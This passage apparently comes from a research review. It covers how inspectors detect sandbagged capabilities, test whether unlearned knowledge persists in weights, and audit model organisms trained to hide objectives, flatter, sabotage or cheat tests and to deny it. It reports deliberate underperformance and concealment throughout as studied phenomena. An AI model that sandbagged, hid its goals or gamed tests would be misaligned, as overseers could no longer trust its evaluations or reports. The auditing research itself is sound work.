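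The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but below their true level, however many answers they saw. When the team had only poor solutions but could recognise good ones, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the poor solutions were not too bad. An inspector therefore needs either correct solutions or a reliable way to grade attempts. The inspector may have neither when the counterpart is better at the task than anyone available to help.

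### An auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could do as well without that knowledge. A red team of three or four people built ten models, some password-locked and some honest, and used five in a trial game and five in the final one. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

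In the trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, and gave some models odd but harmless habits as distractions. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 when it could train them. The table shows the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

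| Model | What it was | Without training | With training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

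The team judged one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since the rules required at least 90% for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every honest model. Its verdicts were still poor, and after the first phase it named Cedar as the only model it would deploy.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes were the natural mistakes of a weaker model. Prompting misled the team because honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. Expectations also misled the team. It found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious because it expected a stronger model, but Yew was a copy of the model the team was using as a trusted reference.

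For each test, the blue team trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose by roughly the amount it had been underperforming, and always above the level that the password produced. The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles. After the answers were known, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one solution would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points.

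The same method raised false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions although it was not deliberately underperforming, and so did the trusted reference model on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

These false alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor checking whether a model was concealing something than for a bargainer. The bargainer wants to know how strong its counterpart can be, and a model that gains 10 points from one example is stronger than it looked, whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues similarly conclude that, in safety testing, removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

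The game had only ten models and one blue team, so its results can't be used to estimate error rates. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not.

### Recovering an ability by editing activations

An inspector with the weights can also change a model's activations while it runs. An early version of this idea disturbed the whole network. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to the weights often improved a sandbagging model's performance before larger amounts degraded it, while honest models only got worse.

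Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, make a much more precise change. They record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. At a few chosen layers, they then set the activations along that direction to their honest value. In one small Qwen model, the value was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edited value was about 60% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, then rose steeply. Deleting the signal sets the value to zero, which is less than a third of the way, and this explains why deletion often fails.

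The team tested this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice science questions. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and noise never recovered more than 3%. Grafting also worked on code-writing models, although it recovered only 39% of the gap in a general-purpose model.

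Grafting is less useful for inspecting a rival's model because the honest activations came from running the model with its password, which an inspector would not have. When Le and colleagues built the reference without the password, recovery fell to about 28% in one comparison. The honest examples can come from a different subject, but they have to involve the same kind of sandbagging. A direction taken from models prompted to fail recovered almost nothing in models trained to fail.

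Grafting and fine-tuning both failed to unlock password-locked models with an extra defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. With the password, those models still scored close to their original level, so an inspector who took the failed attempts as proof of weakness would have greatly underestimated them.

### No method wins everywhere

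*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* looks for sandbagging in how attention heads work together. The researchers recorded every head's output while a model answered the same questions honestly and when told to fail, then measured which heads' outputs varied together. Heads that normally worked as a group were less connected during sandbagging, in all four models and with all four ways of grouping heads. The researchers then trained small corrections to the heads that had lost the most connections.

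The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first four models were instructed to fail MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and scored between 16.5% and 47.3% before elicitation. The last two are password-locked models from an earlier study and took a different test.

| Model | Five worked examples | Random noise | Fine-tuning with an adapter | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 15.6 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
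| Qwen3-32B | 73.0 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.3 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 40.7 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Mistral base, locked | 57.8 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Mistral instruct, locked | 51.4 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 51.6 |

Of these four methods, five worked examples gave the best results for Qwen and the locked Mistral base model, but they made Mistral-24B perform worse than at the start. Adapter fine-tuning alone would have put the locked base model at 39%, when it could reach at least 58%. This is the practical reason for taking the maximum over several procedures.

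Fine-tuning worked poorly on the locked models, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues and Le and colleagues both found that it recovered nearly everything. The training examples may partly explain the difference. The attention-head team took its correct solutions from MMLU, while the locked models had learned to hide knowledge of other, more specialised subjects. Similarly, Oak's hacking score did not improve when Taylor and colleagues trained it on other tasks. An inspector should therefore train on examples that resemble the contest it expects.

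### Revealing an ability or teaching it

One worked solution improved Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, but the password improved it by only 13, so some of the gain must have come from something other than the hidden ability. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability as well as reveal a hidden one, and the difference matters to a bargainer. A counterpart can restore an ability within hours if its weights already contain it, but may not have the data and time to learn a new one before the dispute is over.

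Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. Whenever a model sees a training example, its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so a yes-or-no question costs a guessing model 1 bit. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The excess description length is

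EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), summed over all n training examples.

Two models can both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits, but have different EDLs. If one drops to 0.1 right after the first of ten examples, its EDL is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits. If the other improves by 0.1 bits with each example, its EDL is 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 + 0 = 4.5 bits. The two models' test scores match both before and after training, but the first model needed very little information, which suggests that it already had the ability. The measure is imperfect because a model also absorbs some information just by learning the format of the answers.

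Experiments are consistent with this. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the ability is already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. When they trained only a small share of an adapter's parameters, models with a hidden behaviour picked it up more readily than models without it.

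### Probes that predict success

Probes can estimate capability with less computation, since a model's activations may show whether it will succeed before it has written anything. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, recorded activations at the end of each question and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On maths questions, with GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a predictor that used only the words of the question. The team also used such probes to choose which model should handle each question, and matched the accuracy of its best single model on one maths benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

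The predictions became less reliable as the model's accuracy improved. On the highest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% with the same weights, but the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so the activations still contained some signal that the linear probe missed. It makes sense that activations recorded before the model starts reasoning contain less information about a result that depends on the reasoning.

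A probe may also measure the question's difficulty more than the model's ability to answer it. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that activations revealed how hard a problem is for human students more clearly than how often the model would solve it. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning predicted whether an answer the model had not yet stated would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. Across different questions, a predictor based on question difficulty did about as well. The activations still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so they do contain some information about the model's own attempt.

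The main drawback for a bargainer is that these probes learn from the model's past successes and failures, so the inspector must test the model before training one. If the model sandbagged those tests, the probe will presumably learn to predict the sandbagged results.

### Looking for signs of hiding

Other probes look for the concealment itself. In the auditing game, probes trained to recognise dishonest statements gave Cedar high scores on many tests. This was the best evidence the blue team had before it could train the models, but the team didn't trust it. Baobab's double negatives also set the probes off, and Maple looked suspicious until Taylor and colleagues compared it with a larger set of ordinary conversations after the game. The probes never worked on Oak. Le and colleagues got much better results by using their grafting direction as a detector. Its AUROC was near 1 even on a different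 subject, but fell to 0.42 when the sandbagging had a different origin.

Taylor and colleagues tried three further techniques after learning which models were sandbagging. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the dishonesty probes. Adding noise raised the best score by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it was not, too small a difference to rely on. Sparse autoencoders found features in Cedar and Oak related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature on the same tests in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, was also related to refusal. An investigator who didn't know that could easily have mistaken the feature for evidence of sandbagging.

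Sparse autoencoders did not improve recovery either. In two models that Le and colleagues had told to sandbag, editing autoencoder features recovered 74% and 90% of the performance lost to sandbagging, compared with 88% and 102% for directions taken straight from the activations. So far, sparse autoencoders have been more useful for suggesting what to test than for measuring how capable a model is.

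### Strength outside the weights

All these methods examine the model, but the chance of winning a contest also depends on the resources of the model's owner. A company with a thousand times more computing power can run more copies for longer and keep the best result. It may also have better data and software around the model, and more lawyers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which is about the use of AI in cyberattacks, argues that someone with more compute or a better harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) can exceed any score the developer found in its own evaluations.

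The objection holds for p, the chance of winning. It is also a reason not to rely too much on fine-tuning, which, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, doesn't measure how much a model would gain from tools or a better harness. But the weights still determine how well a model turns resources into results, and an inspector can measure that by testing the model at several budgets. It might find, for example, that the model wins 50% of mock cases with $10 of computing and 70% with $1,000. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to find the top of this range for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to score as high as possible on tests of dangerous abilities, and it still did worse than the company's o3 model.

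To turn such a curve into an estimate of p, the inspector has to know how much its counterpart can spend. The weights don't record the counterpart's money, tools or access to computing power, so the inspector has to get this information elsewhere. Two companies could run identical models, get identical results in every test described here, and still have very different chances of winning.

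## Do suppressed abilities stay in the weights?

Some of a counterpart's strength, unlike its money and tools, may be in its weights without showing in its behaviour. Password-locked models are an artificial example. Developers also suppress abilities in ordinary products, usually for safety, and a bargainer needs to know whether the counterpart could recover those abilities.

### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

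Suppose a counterpart gives no useful answer to any question about computer security. Its developer may have trained it to refuse such questions. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this kind of training discourages a model from using an ability on common inputs but leaves the ability intact.

The developer may instead have tried to erase the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. One method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, so each step makes the model worse at predicting it, and trains normally on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. Another method, RMU, trains the model to produce distorted activations when the unwanted subject comes up.

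The model may instead never have learned the subject, because its training data did not cover it. Such a model can give the same wrong answers as one that has been through unlearning, but it may be much less likely to improve quickly.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights should look the same as they would have if the true date were 1949. In symbols,

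I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity reveals anything about the other.

Training can easily hide a fact without meeting this condition. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., 2026) gives the example of a model whose only weight is also its output. The weight starts at 0, and one training step on a fact whose answer is either +1 or −1 moves it to +0.5 or −0.5. If every later step trains the output towards 0 and halves the weight, then after ten of these steps the weight is about ±0.0005. The output is now so close to 0 that the model appears not to know the fact, but the sign of the weight still gives the answer.

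### How a relearning test works

Probes are not a reliable way to find suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes do not reach high accuracy on models trained with RMU, an unlearning method, even though people can still get those models to reveal the information. Retraining is more powerful, but retraining on the erased facts may teach them to the model again.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining the model on some of the erased facts and testing it on others. One example uses 785 facts about the years events happened, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The inspector retrains the model on 628 of them, then asks it multiple-choice questions with four options about the other 157. The scores below are made up.

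| Model | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning | 70% | 70% |
| After unlearning | 30% | 63% |
| Never learned the facts | 25% | 28% |

Deeb and Roger calculate the recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining, which gives 63/70, or 90%. The retraining examples contained none of the 157 answers, so most of those answers must already have been in the weights. Unlearning had trained the model to get such questions wrong in general, and retraining reversed this.

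Guessing inflates the recovery rate. The model that never learned the facts has a rate of 28/70, or 40%, although its score of 28% is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show any knowledge. Subtracting 25 points from every score separates the two models much more clearly, with rates of 84% for the unlearned model and 7% for the one that never learned the facts.

### What returned in the 2024 experiments

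Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, retraining gave a recovery rate of at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not damaged other abilities much. In one series of tests, stronger unlearning reduced accuracy on unrelated material to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

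To show that the test doesn't teach the answers, they also invented names and birth years that no model could have seen, and retrained an ordinary model on most of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above chance.

In the main exception, the team taught a model the invented birthdays and then applied unlearning, and two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short, late round of training is more superficial and easier to reverse. An ability that a developer added late might therefore be easier to remove than one the model acquired in its original training.

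In a harder test, researchers trained a model to hide particular people's birthdays while still answering questions about others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others, so failing to recover knowledge this way doesn't prove that it is gone.

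The test also works much better for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger note that it is hard to divide programming problems into two sets so that practice on one doesn't help with the other. This seriously limits the test's usefulness to a bargainer, because winning a lawsuit or a price war depends at least as much on skill as on facts.

### How well newer unlearning methods hold up

Later work mostly confirms that unlearning is shallow. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that in one case, fine-tuning an RMU model on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of the suppressed abilities. The research it cites concluded that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

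*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearned knowledge returns because existing methods mostly change the directions along which a model's activations vary most. Retraining easily restores these directions. A new method that targets directions with little variation allowed much less knowledge to return.

Other recent methods have made only partial progress. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than older methods, but not as well as training a new model without the data. With the older methods, the knowledge came back rapidly. In *BLADE* (2026), both the new method and a strong rival became less effective after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material.

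These tests usually allow very little retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains models on 50 documents for at most 500 steps. This is enough to compare methods under equal conditions, but the paper acknowledges that a stronger attempt would recover more from every model. A bargaining opponent with a lot at stake would presumably make one.

Some methods suppress an ability without changing the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes unlearning that changes the weights from methods that alter inputs, activations or outputs while the model runs. These runtime methods may leave the knowledge intact, and an inspector with a copy of the weights, or the model's owner, can avoid them by running the model without them.

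### Identical behaviour, different reserves

Lee and colleagues show most clearly why behaviour alone cannot settle whether a suppressed ability stays in the weights. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialised network to copy the same outputs.

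All three models now performed equally poorly in Korean, so an inspector who could only ask them questions would have rated them as equals. When the team retrained each model on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one relearned the language much faster than the other two, which improved at similar rates. The same thing happened with models that had learned multiplication and division and then copied a model that could only add and subtract.

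A developer may be able to remove an ability more thoroughly by applying unlearning to a model and then training a new network to copy its outputs, which is called distillation. The new network has none of the old weights in which the ability could remain. Lee and colleagues found that it relearned the ability much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

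Distilling into a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mixed its weights with random noise,

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise,

where β sets the strength of the noise, and then trained the damaged network to copy the unlearned model. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. The strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

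Companies often distil large models into smaller ones to save money. If a counterpart's developer applied unlearning to the large model before distilling it, the counterpart may really lack an ability that the large model could quickly regain.

### Leaving the material out of training

The most direct way to keep an ability out of the weights is to filter the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, which removed about 8% of the original training data.

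The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing any options, and filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects. The team then retrained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly weakened circuit-breaking, the strongest of those added safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models.

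Filtering may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, though the largest model they tested had only 1.8 billion weights. According to *DETER* (2026), the same researchers found that suppression was weaker when it began later in training.

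But a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if it is supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A bargaining agent that has never learned patent law could do much better with a search engine. An inspector who finds a real gap in the weights therefore also has to ask whether the agent can look the information up.

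Rosati and colleagues dispute what the *Deep Ignorance* results show about relearning, because models that compute the same function can learn at different speeds under the same training. They rewrote each model's weights without changing its behaviour. The filtered model then learned the training questions about as quickly as the original unfiltered model, and the unfiltered model learned them more slowly than the original filtered one. They also constructed an example in which a model with no information about the answers learns them in one step.

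These runs lasted fewer than 300 training updates, so they don't show that the filtered models would have relearned the knowledge in the longer tests, but they do show that an inspector shouldn't treat relearning speed as proof of whether a model already had the knowledge. Slow relearning may come from the way the weights are written, and fast relearning does not establish that the knowledge was there before. Testing on facts left out of the retraining, as Deeb and Roger do, gives better evidence.

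### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering also had a modest effect in a much larger model. In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. In the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

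The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, despite the missing material. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably affected only the added training and not what K3 already knew. Finding software flaws also depends heavily on general programming skill, which the company was trying to improve. Removing facts about one narrow subject is probably easier than removing an ability that draws on the model's other skills.

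The published scores measure only how each version performs now, so it is unclear how easily the released model could regain the missing 9.5 points. A relearning test would help answer that.

### The Qwen edit

An ability can also be hidden by accident. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, often gets stuck while reasoning and repeats the same few lines until it runs out of space, a problem its documentation mentions. The weight edit reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) was a repair for this. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights, about 0.016%. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) gives the results.

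| Measure | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that ran out of space | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Only 7% of the original model's MATH-500 answers ended before the limit, so at least nine in ten of its wrong answers were unfinished. The test mostly measured whether the model could end its answers, and was a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

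Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running list of 1,024 numbers. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a repetitive version of each, then ran them all through the model. The average difference in activations between the productive and repetitive versions gave a direction, u, in which the list moves when the model loops.

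Astra then examined a weight matrix in each of two layers. The columns of such a matrix are the building blocks of what the layer adds to the list, and some of them push it towards u. Astra changed a column w to

w − α(u · w)u,

where u · w measures how strongly the column pushes in the looping direction. With α = 1, the push disappears. With α = 6, a push of 1 becomes a push of −5, so the column now works against looping. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer, and 64 × 1,024 × 2 gives the 131,072 changed weights.

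On practice problems, removing the push from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and the final edit raised it to 55%. The same kind of change along a random direction gave an accuracy of only 12.5%. The edit contained no mathematics, so the ability to solve the problems must already have been in the weights.

Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but achieved no meaningful gain. Barry reports that the MIT team concluded editing could remove an obstacle but not add a missing ability.

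Finding the edit was much harder than applying it. Franzen reports that the successful attempt took 20.3 hours, including a service outage of nearly five hours, and that Astra could request up to 50 evaluations, each with up to hundreds of examples. Ahmed warns that an edit like this may come from search rather than from understanding the weights. Barry's results support that concern. A standard optimisation method, given Astra's looping direction and choice of layers, found an equally good edit in minutes and changed only an eighth as many weights.

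It matters to a bargainer whether the counterpart's owner finds the repair in time, but not much whether the owner understands it or finds it by trial and error. The owner is far from certain to find it in time. Marasini and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that today's best agents cannot reliably patch language models.

### Estimating a counterpart's reserve strength

If a model refuses a task, an inspector should assume that it has the ability. If it tries the task and fails, a relearning test can give strong evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights, but only weaker evidence that it was not.

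Unlike Deeb and Roger, the inspector also won't have a copy of the model from before unlearning, so it usually can't calculate a recovery rate. It can still compare the retrained model's score with chance, or give the same retraining to an open model known to lack the knowledge and compare the two scores.

Even an uncertain result can change what the inspector should offer. The earlier counterpart's reservation value looked like 0.3 but could be 0.5. Suppose the difference depends on a suppressed ability that would raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, and that fighting would also reduce the payoff to the inspector's side by 0.1. Let q be the probability that the counterpart can restore the ability in time.

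An offer of 0.5 is enough in both cases and leaves the inspector's side with 0.5. An offer of 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if the counterpart accepts. If the counterpart turns out to be strong and fights, the inspector's side can expect only 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. The average result of the lower offer is therefore

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q,

which is worse than 0.5 whenever q is above one half. A relearning test that moved the inspector's estimate of q from 0.3 to 0.8 would be a good reason to offer more, even though the counterpart's behaviour had not changed.

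The counterpart's behaviour can understate its strength even if it isn't bluffing. A developer may have suppressed the ability for safety, or may not have found the repair that would release it. The owner may also have a stronger version of the same model, as Moonshot did when it released K3.1 Pro. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a training technique that concentrates a sensitive ability in a small set of weights, so a developer can delete them from the public version and keep the full model for trusted users. An inspector given only the public version could underestimate the owner's capabilities even with perfect tests.

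## How well do current methods find a model's goals?

A counterpart's reservation value depends on its goals as well as its strength, and an inspector can have a good estimate of its strength without knowing its goals. Researchers have tested several ways of finding a model's goals, mostly on model organisms, which are models that someone has deliberately given a known hidden trait.

These methods can find topics, habits, beliefs or goals. Suppose the counterpart is an agent that sells machine parts. An inspector might learn that the agent's activations concern delivery dates (a topic), that it always asks for a deposit (a habit), or that it thinks this buyer is desperate (a belief about the present situation). The most useful discovery is a goal that holds across situations, such as winning exclusive contracts even at a loss, because it helps predict what the agent will do in a dispute it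 has never faced.

### The 2025 hidden-objective audit

Much of this research builds on an audit that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave a model one hidden objective: to get high scores from reward models, which are separate models that rate answers during training. If a reward model has biases, the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic planted the objective. Anthropic first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as putting chocolate in recipes and avoiding telling people to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on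 47 of these preferences in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model had dozens of odd habits that a single aim explained.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

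Some techniques in the audit took the model out of its usual role as the assistant. Marks and colleagues had it write the next user message, because a model that has learned to withhold information in the assistant's replies may still include it when writing as someone else. They also had it continue plain text outside a conversation. Chat interfaces usually don't allow either technique.

The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. In Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents repeated the investigation with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its activations with a sparse autoencoder. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings,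 the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate the agents' ability.

Searching the data and examining the activations were both important. In one run, the activations led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded when the autoencoder had trained on the same data as the model, and failed when its data left out the invented documents. An autoencoder that rarely sees the idea of "reward-model bias" may never develop a clear feature for it. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder may have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating documents.

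This is a problem for a bargainer, who might obtain a rival's weights but is unlikely to have its training data. The bargainer could train an autoencoder on public text, but it would probably miss a goal that appears only in the rival's private documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so researchers without access to Anthropic's models can now study the question.

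### AuditBench

Testing on one hidden objective can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

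The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it, such as reports of fictional tests. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. It trained half of them to imitate conversations with the confessions removed. For the other half, it also penalised confessing, which worked better. Without training against confession, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the training that penalised confessing reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

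An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the model's behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling (choosing the first words of the model's reply) | 51.6% |
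| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model without examining its internals. Each uses a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts, runs them on the model and returns all the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

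Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Investigators' success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Automated text completion was right more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because it prompted them to reproduce what they had read. A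 company training a negotiator is more likely to use examples of negotiations than thousands of documents describing the negotiator's secret aims, so the 22.2% figure is probably a better guide for such a model.

The investigators mostly found habits, some of which appear only in particular circumstances. The secret preference for Russia is closer to a goal, since it could affect the model's advice on many subjects. But an investigator could succeed by describing the pattern, without finding out what the model would give up for it.

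Much of the difficulty comes from models concealing their goals. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditor identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

### Why accurate tools often fail to help

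Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They gave the tools' output to another model and asked it whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test were often of little help to the investigator.

One reason is that the investigator didn't use the tools enough. It never used the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Other tools distracted it. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as usual, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours. Pushing a model towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have.

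The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

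In other cases, the investigator only needed to know the topic to find the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On an easy version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance that indicated what to ask about, and in 14 with an activation oracle.

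### Activation oracles

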